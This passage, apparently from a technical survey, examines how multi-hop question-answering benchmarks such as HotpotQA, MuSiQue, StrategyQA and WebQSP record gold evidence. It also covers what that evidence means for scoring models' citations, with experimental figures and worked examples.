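Memory is a bigger problem with current models. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of gold evidence at a time from 300 HotpotQA questions and tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. Average accuracy fell from 81.2% to 69.7%. Removing a similar amount of background text made no difference, so the drop came from losing the evidence. But when a model had answered correctly with the full text, removing a piece of evidence led to a wrong answer in only 16.6% of cases. The experiment can't separate answers the models remembered from those they reached through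 a shortcut in the remaining text.

Weak distractors do seem to be part of the explanation. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) introduced a version of HotpotQA with complete but false chains of evidence leading to other answers. On 300 questions from this version, Tao and colleagues found that removing a piece of evidence led to a wrong answer in 48.9% of cases. The questions weren't the same ones, and a false chain may also override an answer that a model remembers, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. (The makers of MuSiQue chose a different remedy and filtered out questions with a step that a model could answer without the one before it.)

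### What this means for citations

Min and colleagues discuss a question about the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. One gold paragraph identifies the animal as the bonobo, and the other gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. A model can answer from the second gold paragraph alone because none of the other nine paragraphs describes an animal.

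If the model then cites only the bonobo paragraph, its citation accurately shows what it used. Scored by paragraph, the citation has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. Another model might answer in the same way but also cite a second paragraph because it mentions the reserve. That model gets a perfect score, even though it also answered without connecting the two paragraphs.

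A good reply to this complaint is that citations are for readers, and a reader who sees only the bonobo paragraph cannot check the answer, because that paragraph doesn't mention the reserve. By the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues, it does not support the full statement that the reserve's animal used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. The model could skip the other paragraph because it could rule out the distractors, but the reader doesn't have that list of candidates. It is therefore fair to mark the first model down if the score is meant to measure corroborative attribution, but a high score should not be treated as a sign that the model combined the evidence.

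The reply doesn't cover every question. The reader, too, needs only one sentence to answer a question about the release date of Poison's song, or about whether two things are both magazines when the first is not. In such cases the recorded evidence contains more than anyone needs, and a model that cites only the sufficient part loses points for no good reason. The Kaiser Ventures question is a debatable case, because one paragraph is enough to identify the founder, but a reader who also wants to check the remark about shipbuilding needs the other.

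HotpotQA also doesn't record how its supporting sentences fit together. To represent the reasoning behind each question as a graph in *GRS-QA*, Pahilajani, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) had to add the connections themselves. They drew an arrow from one sentence to the other for bridge questions and left the sentences unconnected for comparison questions. HotpotQA's own scores measure only which sentences a system selected, not whether it ordered them sensibly or explained the link between them.

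### Learning to find the supporting sentences

The sentence labels are still useful for testing systems that add citations to an existing answer. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) used them to evaluate SynQA, a method for training small models to add such citations. Given a question, an answer and a text, the model has to pick the sentences that support the answer.

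Human labels for this task are expensive, so SynQA generates training examples starting from the evidence. It selects sentences from Wikipedia, following links between articles to form chains. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then writes a question and answer that these sentences support, so the correct citations are already known. SynQA also adds similar articles as distractors. The researchers trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on about a million such examples.

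| Model | Precision on HotpotQA | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, no training for the task | 5.3 | 28.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama 70B, no training for the task | 87.6 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama 1B, trained with SynQA | 89.6 | 69.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama 1B, trained on human labels from HotpotQA and SQuAD | 87.0 | 85.2 | 86.1 |

The large model rarely picked a wrong sentence, but it missed more than 60% of the supporting ones. On SQuAD, where a single sentence is usually enough, its recall was 95.6%. It could therefore recognize supporting sentences but had trouble finding all of them. The small model may have done better partly because of its training examples, since SynQA builds its chains from Wikipedia links much as HotpotQA's makers did.

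A model trained on HotpotQA's labels alone scored an F1 of 83.5 on HotpotQA but only 56.0 on SQuAD, where the SynQA model reached 96.1. The HotpotQA-trained model found most of the right sentences in SQuAD, but well over half of those it picked were wrong, apparently because it had learned that an answer always needs several supporting sentences.

Radevski and colleagues also tested whether the selected sentences help people judge if an answer is correct. Twelve participants took an average of 149 seconds per answer with SynQA's sentences highlighted and 172 seconds without highlights. Their accuracy was 86.4% with the highlights and 84.1% without, a difference too small to mean much with twelve people. With highlights from the untrained small model, accuracy was 77.3%, so poor citations may make people less accurate than having no citations.

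A model that finds the right sentences in Wikipedia may still struggle with other kinds of text. In *ResearchQA*, Imran and Solanky (2026) decided against using HotpotQA to test assistants that answer questions about scientific papers, because encyclopedia articles lack the dense numbers and descriptions of methods found in research. HotpotQA's evidence is narrower still, because it all comes from the opening paragraphs of articles. Some answers in their own benchmark also need evidence from several places, but the benchmark doesn't require a single fixed set of sentences. Each required section of a paper can have several acceptable passages, and a model gets credit for the section if it cites any of them.

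## How does MuSiQue make each piece of evidence necessary?

Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's questions to need two paragraphs, but many turned out to need only one. For MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues instead joined existing questions that each need one paragraph into longer ones. They then used trained models to discard combinations in which a model could answer one part without the other.

For example, MuSiQue combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Nujoma is the bridge entity. The paragraph about the first president is necessary only if a model can't find Pohamba without first identifying Nujoma.

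### Why longer questions invite shortcuts

If a model gets each hop of a question right with probability p, independently of the other hops, it gets all k hops right with probability at most pᵏ. The model could instead skip to the last hop and, for example, pick the only person the paragraphs describe as succeeding someone else. The probability r that this shortcut works doesn't depend on how many hops the model skips.

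If a model completes each hop with probability p = 0.9, it completes all of them with probability 0.81 for two hops, 0.73 for three and 0.66 for four. A shortcut that succeeds with probability r = 0.7 is therefore less reliable than following every hop for two- and three-hop questions, but more reliable for four-hop questions. Adding hops can thus give a model more reason to skip them. Trivedi and colleagues aimed to push r below pᵏ, where k is the number of hops, so that a model would do better by following every hop.

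The scores of two models from the MuSiQue paper are consistent with this. One split each question into hops and answered them in order. Its F1 was 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions. The other read all the paragraphs and answered directly, and its F1 was about 42 whatever the number of hops. We would expect a flat score from a model that often goes straight to the last hop, although the scores alone don't prove that this model did.

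### The MuSiQue condition

Let M be a strong question-answering model and C the set of paragraphs it receives. Each hop i has its own single-hop question qᵢ with the answer aᵢ. If qᵢ mentions the answer aⱼ to an earlier question qⱼ, the test hides that mention. A multi-hop question meets the MuSiQue condition if both of these hold:

- M(qᵢ with aⱼ hidden; C) ≠ aᵢ, for every qᵢ that depends on an earlier qⱼ
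- M(qᵢ; no paragraphs) ≠ aᵢ, for every qᵢ

To guard against disconnected reasoning, the model must fail at a hop if it lacks the answer to the previous hop. It must also fail if it has the question but no paragraphs, since it could then be answering from memory. In the Namibia example, the model must be unable to answer "Who succeeded [blank]?" from the paragraphs, or to name the country's first president without them.

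A question can meet the condition for one model M but fail it for a stronger or better-informed one.

### From single questions to chains

Trivedi and colleagues collected single-hop questions from five Wikipedia-based datasets: SQuAD, Natural Questions, the English part of MLQA, T-REx and Zero Shot RE. Each question came with an answer and a paragraph containing the answer. For Natural Questions, they used the marked long answer as the paragraph.

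If 5% of single-hop questions were faulty, about 19% of the four-hop questions made by joining them would contain at least one faulty question. The researchers therefore removed single-hop questions that none of five trained models could answer even partly. They also removed those whose paragraph lacked the answer or was very short or very long.

MuSiQue then paired questions when the answer to one was a named entity mentioned in the other. The two questions had to have different supporting paragraphs, and the final answer could not appear in the first question. Because one name can refer to several things, three automatic tools checked that both mentions meant the same entity. Crowd workers later rejected only 8% of the pairs for joining different entities.

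The filter then tested both questions in each pair. Two models tried to answer the head question, which comes first, without any paragraph. Trivedi and colleagues kept it if the average answer F1 was below 0.5. For the tail question, they hid the bridge entity and gave the models the gold paragraph and nine distractors. They kept the question if the average answer F1 was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 if the models did not both identify exactly the right paragraph. A pair survived only if both questions passed. This filter is slightly weaker than the full condition because it tested only head questions without paragraphs.

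The surviving pairs could be linked into longer questions, since the tail of one pair may be the head of another. Trivedi and colleagues used six shapes:

| Shape | Question | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops in a row | Who succeeded the first President of Namibia? | Sam Nujoma → Hifikepunye Pohamba |
| Three hops in a row | What currency is used where Billy Giles died? | Belfast → Northern Ireland → pound sterling |
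| Two separate facts that meet in a third hop | When did the establishment that McDonaldization is named after first open in the country where Horndean is? | McDonald's and England → 1974 |
| Four hops in a row | When did Napoleon occupy the city in which the mother of the person who introduced Louis XVI style at court died? | Marie Antoinette → Maria Theresa → Vienna → 1805 |
| Two separate facts that meet, then one more hop | How many Germans live in the colonial holding in Aruba's continent that Prazeres's country governed? | South America and Portugal → Brazil → 5 million |
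| Two hops in a row and a separate fact that meet in a fourth hop | When did the people who captured Malakoff come to the region where Philipsburg is? | Saint Martin → Caribbean, and the French → 1625 |

They limited how often a bridge entity or single-hop question could recur, so that a few popular ones wouldn't dominate.

### Keeping the test material apart

A model might still recognize parts of a question from its training examples. Trivedi and colleagues therefore split the data so that no single-hop question, single-hop answer or gold paragraph from the training set appears in the validation or test sets. For example, if one step of a training question is to identify Nujoma as Namibia's first president, no test question includes that step.

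MuSiQue then added distractors to bring each question's set to 20 paragraphs. It found them by searching with the single-hop questions after removing the intermediate answers. For the Namibia question, such a search should favor paragraphs about other presidents and successions. All the distractors came from paragraphs that supported questions in the cleaned single-hop dataset, so they also looked like evidence.

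Finally, 17 crowd workers, chosen from 100 candidates, saw the steps and paragraphs for each question. They checked that the bridge mentions referred to the same entity and combined the steps into one question, using two sentences if needed. The finished set, MuSiQue-Ans, has 24,814 questions: 16,899 with two hops, 5,910 with three and 2,005 with four. The training set has 19,938 of them, the validation set 2,417 and the test set 2,459.

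### Did the shortcuts get harder?

The original filter kept 26.5% of tail questions and 74.5% of head questions. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated it on the final validation set, using models trained on the final training data, it would have kept 79.0% of tail questions and 87.7% of head questions. By this test, about one in five tail questions still had a shortcut. Part of the improvement may come from the change in training data, since the new models had no overlapping examples to learn from.

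They also compared MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, a 2020 benchmark with questions built from hand-written rules. They trained the models on about 20,000 examples from each benchmark and had the same crowd workers answer 125 questions from each. All scores are F1, and the evidence scores are for whole paragraphs.

| Test | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: answer | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
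| People: evidence | 92.5 | 99.3 | 93.9 |
| Model that reads one paragraph: answer | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning: answer | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Disconnected reasoning: evidence | 93.0 | 98.5 | 63.4 |
| Model that doesn't see the question: evidence | 67.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 |

People found the gold paragraphs among 20 with an F1 of 93.9, so a careful reader can recognize the evidence. The one-paragraph model scored about half as high on MuSiQue as on the other benchmarks.

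However, the lower scores for disconnected reasoning on MuSiQue are partly due to its harder questions. The same type of model had an ordinary answer F1 of 47.3 on MuSiQue and 79.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Disconnected reasoning could therefore account for about 80% of its points on either benchmark, so the points it earned on MuSiQue were no better evidence of connected reasoning than those it earned on 2WikiMultihopQA.

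Trivedi and colleagues also left out individual construction steps to measure each one's effect. Without the filter, the one-paragraph model's answer score rose from 32.0 to 59.2, though a model wrote the questions for this version, so wording may account for some of the change. Separating the training and test material mattered even more. With an ordinary random split, the one-paragraph model reached 85.1. A model that saw the paragraphs but not the question reached 69.5, because it could often guess which answer the paragraphs were meant to support.

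The choice of distractors mainly affected the evidence scores. When the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, the model that couldn't see the question identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4, about the same as on HotpotQA. With MuSiQue's distractors, it scored zero. A system therefore can't pick out MuSiQue's evidence just by recognizing what kind of paragraph it is, which makes MuSiQue a better test of citations than HotpotQA in one important respect.

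### Unanswerable twins

A second version, MuSiQue-Full, pairs every question with an unanswerable twin. The twin has the same wording, but its paragraphs no longer contain the answer to one randomly chosen hop. In the Namibia example, the twin might have no paragraph that mentions Sam Nujoma. A model should then mark the question as unanswerable from the paragraphs, even if it learned the answer, Pohamba, in training. The twins therefore test grounding more directly than the original questions, where an answer learned in training counts as correct.

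MuSiQue scores the answerable and unanswerable versions of a question together. If a model misjudges whether either version is answerable, it gets no points for the pair. Otherwise, it gets its usual answer or evidence score on the answerable version. A model that always answers or always declines therefore scores zero.

The full models scored 14 to 17 points lower on answers and 33 to 44 points lower on evidence than on MuSiQue-Ans. The one-paragraph model fell from 35.7 to 2.3, as expected from a system that can't detect whether the other paragraphs are present.

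Each unanswerable twin must lack a fact needed to answer the question. One of the researchers read 50 examples and agreed with the answerable or unanswerable label on 45. Because the sample is small, the true share of correct labels could be from about 79% to 96%. A paragraph can also convey a fact without using the exact words that the makers searched for, so some evidence can remain after the answer is removed.

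### The recorded steps

MuSiQue keeps the single-hop question, answer and gold paragraph used to construct each hop. Unlike HotpotQA's sentence labels, this record, called the question's decomposition, shows which fact depends on which.

Knowing the right steps helps a model, but isn't enough to solve the questions. When Trivedi and colleagues gave their best step-by-step model the recorded decomposition instead of making it work out its own, its answer score rose by 9.4 points and its evidence score by 7.3, but it still scored well below people.

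In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used MuSiQue's question steps to create training labels without the recorded answers. Models answered each single-hop question and inserted the result into the next one, and the final answer became the label for the full question. In the first round, 45% of the labels from a model with 2 billion parameters were correct, compared with 65% from one with 9 billion. Most errors arose at the last step.

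Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026), in *CONRAG*, gave a system the starting entity and the final answer, and asked it to recover the bridge entities between them. This works only for questions without branches, so they used 2,066 of MuSiQue's 2,417 validation questions. The rest, about one in seven, combine separate facts, so a single ordered list of citations would not show how their evidence fits together.

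The recorded steps also differ from an explanation that a model writes afterwards. In *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners* (2024), one annotator checked 100 examples from a MuSiQue-based dataset with model-written reasoning. In 19 examples, the answer was correct but the reasoning was faulty, usually because steps were missing. The faults affected 12% of the two-hop examples and half of the four-hop ones, though there were few four-hop examples. The annotator also judged that a model could answer nine of the 100 questions by matching keywords.

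### Odd questions and doubtful evidence

Automatic joining can produce a question that follows the rules but makes little sense. Tao and colleagues found seven defective questions in a sample of 80. They hand-checked only the questions that at most two of nine models answered correctly, so they may have missed others.

One defective question asks "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?" The recorded answer is Ahmad Shah Qajar, but Mahmoud Mirza is also a child of that father, and all nine models named him. Another asks which county borders Bancroft's county, although several do. The wording of a four-hop question, which refers to "people from whom new coins were a proclamation of independence", makes no sense. Each part may have made sense before the parts were joined, and the filter tested only whether a model could skip a part, not whether a person would ask the whole question.

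The gold paragraphs also may not always contain the needed fact. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) used a model to judge whether the passages retrieved by a system contained the fact needed for each hop. In 27.3% of 6,401 hops, the system had retrieved the gold paragraph, but the judge couldn't find the fact. One example needs a character's name that the gold paragraph doesn't state.

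The 27.3% probably overestimates the share of faulty evidence. A stricter count, which matched gold paragraphs to individual hops, found 598 such cases, or about 9%. The judge also tended to miss facts that people could find. It disagreed with a human annotator on 16 of 200 examples, and in 12 of those the human thought the passages were sufficient. Still, some weak evidence is to be expected, because the cleaning step checked that the answer appeared in the paragraph, which doesn't guarantee that the paragraph states how the answer relates to the question.

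Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Hi-Q*, also found faults in the annotations. Their system searches for evidence and splits a question further when it can't find enough. Of 100 cases in which the system reported that it had too little evidence, they attributed 14 to errors in the benchmark. This share can't be taken as the error rate for all of MuSiQue, because faulty questions are more likely to lead to such reports. To require citations of the gold documents, they used a filtered set of 634 questions whose annotations they considered reliable enough; in the unfiltered data, a missing citation can result from an error in the benchmark.

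### Models that know the facts

The filter used Longformer, a language model from 2020. Longformer could not name Namibia's first president without a paragraph, but a current model may be able to. In the original experiments, a model given only the questions had an answer F1 of 4.6. Kim and colleagues tested newer models closed-book on 1,000 validation questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 21.7 and GPT-5 scored 37.6. When GPT-5 rewrote parts of questions as searches, it often filled in bridge entities that had not appeared in any retrieved passage.

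The gold paragraphs are correspondingly less necessary for current models. Tao and colleagues repeated their HotpotQA removal test on 790 MuSiQue questions with the same three models. Removing one gold paragraph lowered average accuracy from 87.4% to 65.4%, while removing background text left it at 87.3%. But when a model had answered correctly with all the paragraphs, removing a gold one made the answer wrong only 27.4% of the time.

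The figure for HotpotQA was 16.6%, so MuSiQue's evidence seems to matter more. But in nearly three-quarters of cases, a current model could answer without a paragraph that the benchmark lists as necessary. Tao and colleagues later rewrote the questions around invented entities, partly to rule out answers from memory.

### Beyond the 20 paragraphs

Even for a model with no relevant knowledge, the condition holds only for a particular set of paragraphs. Hiding Nujoma's name makes the tail question hard because the set includes other plausible answers. If another set mentioned only Pohamba as succeeding anyone, the first hop would be unnecessary.

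A larger collection could also contain a sentence that calls Pohamba the second president of Namibia, which would answer the question in one hop. A system that cited that sentence would give the reader good support, but it might get no credit because it cited neither gold paragraph.

Many researchers now have systems search a larger collection instead of giving them the 20 paragraphs. Kim and colleagues used one collection of 11,656 passages, pooled from the paragraph sets for 1,000 questions, and another of 139,416 from the whole benchmark. Searching either collection is closer to real searching, but it also gives a system more chances to find evidence that the benchmark's creators never considered. On the open web, a system may reach the same answer in fewer steps, so the gold paragraphs are best treated as one sufficient set of evidence.

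## What counts as evidence when StrategyQA asks for only yes or no?

The wording of a MuSiQue question such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" shows which facts to look up. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, whose questions leave the reader to work that out. To answer the title question, the reader has to think of comparing Aristotle's lifetime with the date of the first laptop. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" needs the same facts but states the comparison. As a rule of thumb, Geva and colleagues call a question implicit if describing the steps to answer it takes content words that the question doesn't contain.

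StrategyQA has 2,780 questions, 2,290 for training and 490 for testing. They average fewer than 10 words, compared with 13.7 in HotpotQA. Each question comes with a yes-or-no answer, a decomposition into steps, and Wikipedia paragraphs for the steps. These paragraphs are the gold evidence. The Allen Institute for AI describes them on its dataset page as evidence for the answer to each step, which is narrower than evidence for the final answer. For the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", one paragraph can date the philosopher and another the laptop, but the "no" comes from comparing the two dates.

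### Writing and filtering the questions

HotpotQA's workers saw evidence paragraphs, but StrategyQA's writers saw only the title of a popular Wikipedia page, a short description, and the answer their question should have. They wrote a question and listed the facts needed to answer it. The required answer varied to keep "yes" and "no" roughly balanced.

Eight language models then tried to answer each question. Five stayed fixed, while the researchers kept retraining the other three on the questions collected so far, to catch recurring patterns. The researchers rejected a question if at least four of the five fixed models, or all three retrained models, answered it correctly. This removed 3,305 questions and left 2,835, of which 55 later turned out to have wrong answers.

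Some of those rejections must have been due to luck. If all the models had guessed at random, at least four of the five would have been right 19% of the time, and all three of the others would have been right 12.5% of the time. Together, the two rules would have rejected about 29% of questions that no model could answer. The real models were not independent, so this estimate is rough, but a rejected question didn't necessarily contain a shortcut.

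### Steps with and without paragraphs

In the next task, a worker received the question, the answer and the writer's facts, and wrote the decomposition. For each step, the worker had to name a Wikipedia page likely to contain the answer. This discouraged steps that nobody could look up, such as "What items did Aristotle use?" The average question has 2.9 steps.

Three workers then separately searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered each step. If a step only combined earlier answers, they labeled it "operation" and gave no paragraph. Some steps need both a paragraph and an operation. For "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?", the steps are to find the penguin's natural habitat, find the conditions that make that habitat suitable, and check whether Miami has all of them. The last step requires both facts about Miami and a comparison.

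Workers could also tick a box to report that they had found partial evidence for a step, or none. Geva and colleagues describe no separate label for common knowledge, so a step without a paragraph may rest on something too obvious for an encyclopedia to state, a fact that Wikipedia lacks, or a fact that the worker missed.

For 88.3% of the questions, the three workers between them found evidence for every step that needed it. Experts reviewed one worker's paragraphs for each of 100 questions and judged them sufficient for 79. For 12 of the other 21, they expected Wikipedia to contain the missing evidence, so a system that searches well could cite better paragraphs than the recorded ones.

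### Several good choices

Even workers following the same steps often chose different paragraphs. Geva and colleagues measured agreement between two workers by dividing the number of paragraphs that both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. Two workers who each pick two paragraphs and share one would score 1/3. Average agreement was 0.43 for paragraphs and 0.69 for the pages containing them.

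Most of this disagreement seems to arise because more than one paragraph can serve as good evidence. When reviewers checked 217 steps, a majority accepted the chosen paragraphs as valid evidence for 93% of the steps.

The reasoning steps can vary too. Two workers independently decomposed each of 50 questions and always arrived at the same final answer. They followed the same reasoning in 44 cases and reasoned differently in five, and in the remaining case one of the decompositions was explicit. But the dataset records only one decomposition per question. The three workers' paragraphs all support the steps in that decomposition, so a system that reasons differently may match none of them.

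Experts who searched for evidence themselves found 51% of the gold paragraphs on average, or 59% when they could see the decomposition. A careful reader could therefore have a citation recall of about one-half on StrategyQA.

### How well people and early models did

The researchers answered 100 questions themselves with access to Wikipedia and got 87% right. They averaged only 1.25 searches per question because they already knew some of the facts. Most of their errors came from not finding the evidence. They compared this with a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, that they had trained on related datasets and then on StrategyQA:

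| What the model received | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 63.6% |
| Paragraphs found by searching with the question | 63.6% |
| Paragraphs found by searching with the recorded steps | 62.0% |
| The gold paragraphs | 70.7% |
| The gold paragraphs and the recorded steps | 72.0% |

Always answering "no" would have scored 53.9%. The gold paragraphs helped, but search results didn't, probably because the search rarely found those paragraphs. The top ten results included only 17% of the gold paragraphs when the search used the question, and 28% when it used the recorded steps. These figures are low because the search engine matches words, and the questions were written to share few words with the evidence.

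### What a "no" needs from its sources

To apply the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues, we first have to turn the answer into a full statement: "Aristotle did not use a laptop." Probably no Wikipedia paragraph contains this statement, so a reader has to infer it by comparing when Aristotle lived with when laptops were invented, and by assuming that nobody can use a device before it exists. Few people would object to that assumption, but they could more easily disagree about which conditions matter in the penguin question.

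The answer word also doesn't help find a source. Bohnet and colleagues could improve citations by choosing a passage that contained the system's answer, but with StrategyQA, the word "no" may appear in many irrelevant passages and be missing from the relevant ones.

A fairer test would ask the model for its reasons as well as its yes-or-no answer. "Aristotle died in 322 BC" and "the first laptops appeared in the 1980s" can each have a citation that a reader can check, and the conclusion follows from the two together. A metric that requires a separate source for every sentence would penalize the conclusion, even though StrategyQA treats such a step as an operation that needs no paragraph.

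Scoring those citations against the gold paragraphs can still give no credit to evidence that supports the answer. Take the question "Can the President of Mexico vote in New Mexico primaries?" The recorded steps are to find the citizenship requirements for voting in New Mexico and for being President of Mexico, then compare them. Suppose a model answers "no" and cites one paragraph saying that New Mexico's voters must live in the state and another saying that the president lives in Mexico City. If neither is a gold paragraph, the model's citation precision and recall are both zero.

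Its evidence is at least as good as the recorded evidence. People can hold two citizenships, so the recorded steps lead to "no" only if the reader also assumes the president isn't a US citizen. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) acknowledges that comparing citations with a single gold document can miss other good sources. In StrategyQA, the alternatives include other lines of reasoning as well as other sources for the same fact.

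A correct yes or no is also weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct answer in the other benchmarks. A model that knows the answers to half the questions and guesses the rest at random will score about 75%, and a third of its correct answers will be guesses. Scoring citations on only the correctly answered questions, as Buchmann and Gurevych did on MuSiQue, would therefore include many guesses.

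### When models leave out the citation

Models can also avoid the problem by answering only "yes" or "no", without a source. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with two small open models that were supposed to follow each claim with a document's identifier and a word-for-word quote. They used ASQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ExpertQA (questions from 32 fields) rather than StrategyQA, and only BioASQ and ExpertQA include yes-or-no questions.

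The simplest version used only the prompt to request citations. In another, software restricted the model's output to valid citations with exact quotes. In a third, software matched slightly inaccurate quotes to the source afterwards. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer.

| Method | BioASQ, yes or no | ExpertQA, yes or no |
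|---|---|---|
| No citations requested | 38.6 | 49.0 |
| Citations requested in the prompt | 81.8 | 60.7 |
| Quotes matched to the source afterwards | 69.5 | 48.4 |
| Output restricted to valid citations | 63.9 | 38.5 |

The prompt-only version scored highest, but Yeginbergen and colleagues attribute this to omitted citations rather than better grounding. Citation rates were lowest for yes-or-no questions in every version. The models tended to answer directly and add a citation only after one or two unsupported sentences, if at all.

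The omissions are a good reason not to read 81.8 as a score for grounded answers, but it's less clear that they caused the high score. Models that weren't asked for citations scored lowest on BioASQ, which would be odd if omitting citations helped. The stricter versions may also have lost points because, after repeatedly failing to produce a valid citation, they returned a statement that the documents couldn't answer the question instead of "yes" or "no". Yeginbergen and colleagues acknowledge that neither of these versions offers a principled way to ground a binary answer.

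### Few tests use the recorded paragraphs

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 scores citations against StrategyQA's own evidence paragraphs, and some researchers seem to overlook them. *Retrieval Feedback Memory Enhancement Large Model Retrieval Generation Method* (2025) describes StrategyQA as having no explicit evidence paragraphs. The dataset does include them, but models usually receive the questions without them.

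Many experiments use StrategyQA closed-book. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, gave twelve models 625 two-step questions without any passages. Each model answered the question directly, then answered the recorded steps one at a time, inserting its first answer into the second step. The researchers checked whether the two final answers agreed. Models whose answers agreed more often were also more accurate (correlation 0.94), and a new model's agreement rate predicted its accuracy to within about 2 percentage points on average. This check is useful for detecting faulty reasoning, but it can't test grounding because the models had no source to rely on or cite.

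Other researchers check sources they retrieve themselves instead of the ones recorded in StrategyQA. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) compares each sentence of a model's explanation with a paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia, and uses the results to choose the final answer. The system in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's long answer into separate facts, searches the web for each one, corrects any that conflict with the results, and attaches the snippets it found. On StrategyQA, its combined score for attribution precision and recall was 0.53 with GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.68 with Gemini. These scores measure how well web snippets support the sentences of a long answer, so an answer could score well and still reach the wrong yes-or-no verdict.

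Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RCER*, come closer to using the original evidence. They had a system search a collection of 9,254 passages to answer 1,000 StrategyQA questions. Their measures of evidence concern which passages the system retrieves and selects, not which ones it cites, and their main analysis of retrieval covers HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. For StrategyQA, their main results give only accuracy:

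| Method, all with the model Qwen3.8-27B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No passages | 74.9% |
| One search with the question, then answer | 75.8% |
| Full system | 87.4% |
| Full system without repeated searches | 86.0% |
| Full system without its written analysis when answering | 81.2% |

As in the original experiments, searching with only the question barely helped. The full system did much better, but repeated searching accounts for little of the gain. More of it came from having the model write an analysis of how the passages fit together and then use that analysis to answer. The analysis can draw on parametric knowledge as well as the passages, so we can't credit all of the 12.5-point improvement over the closed-book score to grounding.

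## What evidence do WebQSP and Mintaka give from a knowledge graph?

WebQSP's evidence consists of recorded queries that a computer can run on Freebase to retrieve the answers. This is more exact than StrategyQA's paragraphs, which support an answer only after a reader works out how they fit together. Mintaka provides only links to Wikidata entities.

### How experts wrote the queries

WebQSP's questions come from WebQuestions, a 2013 dataset of questions from Google's search suggestions. Crowd workers found the answers for WebQuestions on the Freebase website. Yih and colleagues recruited five annotators who knew how Freebase was organized and had them label all 5,810 questions again.

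The annotators built each query in three stages. Software suggested entities that the question might mention, and the annotator picked one as the topic entity, where the search of the graph starts. The annotator then chose the relation, or short chain of relations, that leads from the topic entity to the answer. Finally, the annotator added any constraints needed to exclude wrong answers, such as a date or a type of role. The software turned these choices into SPARQL. About 3% of the questions didn't fit the three stages, so annotators had to edit their queries by hand.

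The annotators wrote complete queries for 4,737 questions but couldn't write one for the other 1,073. Some of these had no clear meaning, such as "where did romans go?" Others asked something Freebase wasn't suited to answer, such as where to watch free television online in Canada.

WebQSP's annotators were told to write the query that would give the right answer if Freebase were complete and correct. A query can therefore express the question perfectly and still return a wrong or incomplete answer. The advantage is that the query can stay correct when the answer changes. If Chris Hemsworth has a child with someone new, the query for "Who does Chris Hemsworth have a baby with?" stays the same, and running it on updated data gives the new answer. But WebQSP's queries use the 9 August 2015 version of Freebase, which was the last, so there is no updated data to run them on.

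A query also distinguishes between relations that lead to similar answers. For a question about the songs Justin Bieber wrote, the correct relation goes from a composer to compositions, but one wrong candidate followed the relation from an artist to recorded tracks. The two lists presumably share many songs, so the answers alone don't reliably show which relation is correct. When Yih and colleagues trained the same system on queries instead of answers, its average F1 rose from 66.8 to 71.7.

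Most of the questions are simple. *Enrich-on-Graph* (2025) reports that 65.5% need one hop, 34.5% need two, and none need more. However, 48.8% have two or more answers, and each answer needs its own support.

### From a query to a citation

Yih and colleagues use the question "who voiced meg on family guy?" as their example. The annotator could start from either the character, Meg Griffin, or the television series. Starting from Meg Griffin gives a query with four conditions. Here they are with names in place of Freebase's codes, where x is the answer and y is another unknown:

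- (Meg Griffin, appeared in TV program, y)
- (y, actor, x)
- (y, series, Family Guy)
- (y, performance type, voice)

The unknown y is a node that Freebase uses to group several facts about one event or relationship, in this case one actor's time in the role. In *Semantic Parsing via Staged Query Graph Generation*, Yih, Chang and colleagues (2015) show a small part of Freebase in which two actors, Lacey Chabert and Mila Kunis, are each connected to Meg Griffin through a separate node. If both nodes carry the "voice" label, the query returns both names.

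The names are not yet a citation. The query asks only for x, so a researcher has to change it to return y as well, and then put the results back into the four conditions. If we call the node for Kunis "appearance K", a citation for her has to name these triples:

- (Meg Griffin, appeared in TV program, appearance K)
- (appearance K, actor, Mila Kunis)
- (appearance K, series, Family Guy)
- (appearance K, performance type, voice)

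Chabert needs four more triples with her own node, so the full answer to this six-word question rests on eight triples. None is much use alone. "Appearance K, actor, Mila Kunis" doesn't show which character she played, and the node has no ordinary name to look up. Each actor's triples must also share a node. A system that cited the actor from Kunis's node and the series from Chabert's would seem to cover both conditions without showing that Kunis was in *Family Guy*.

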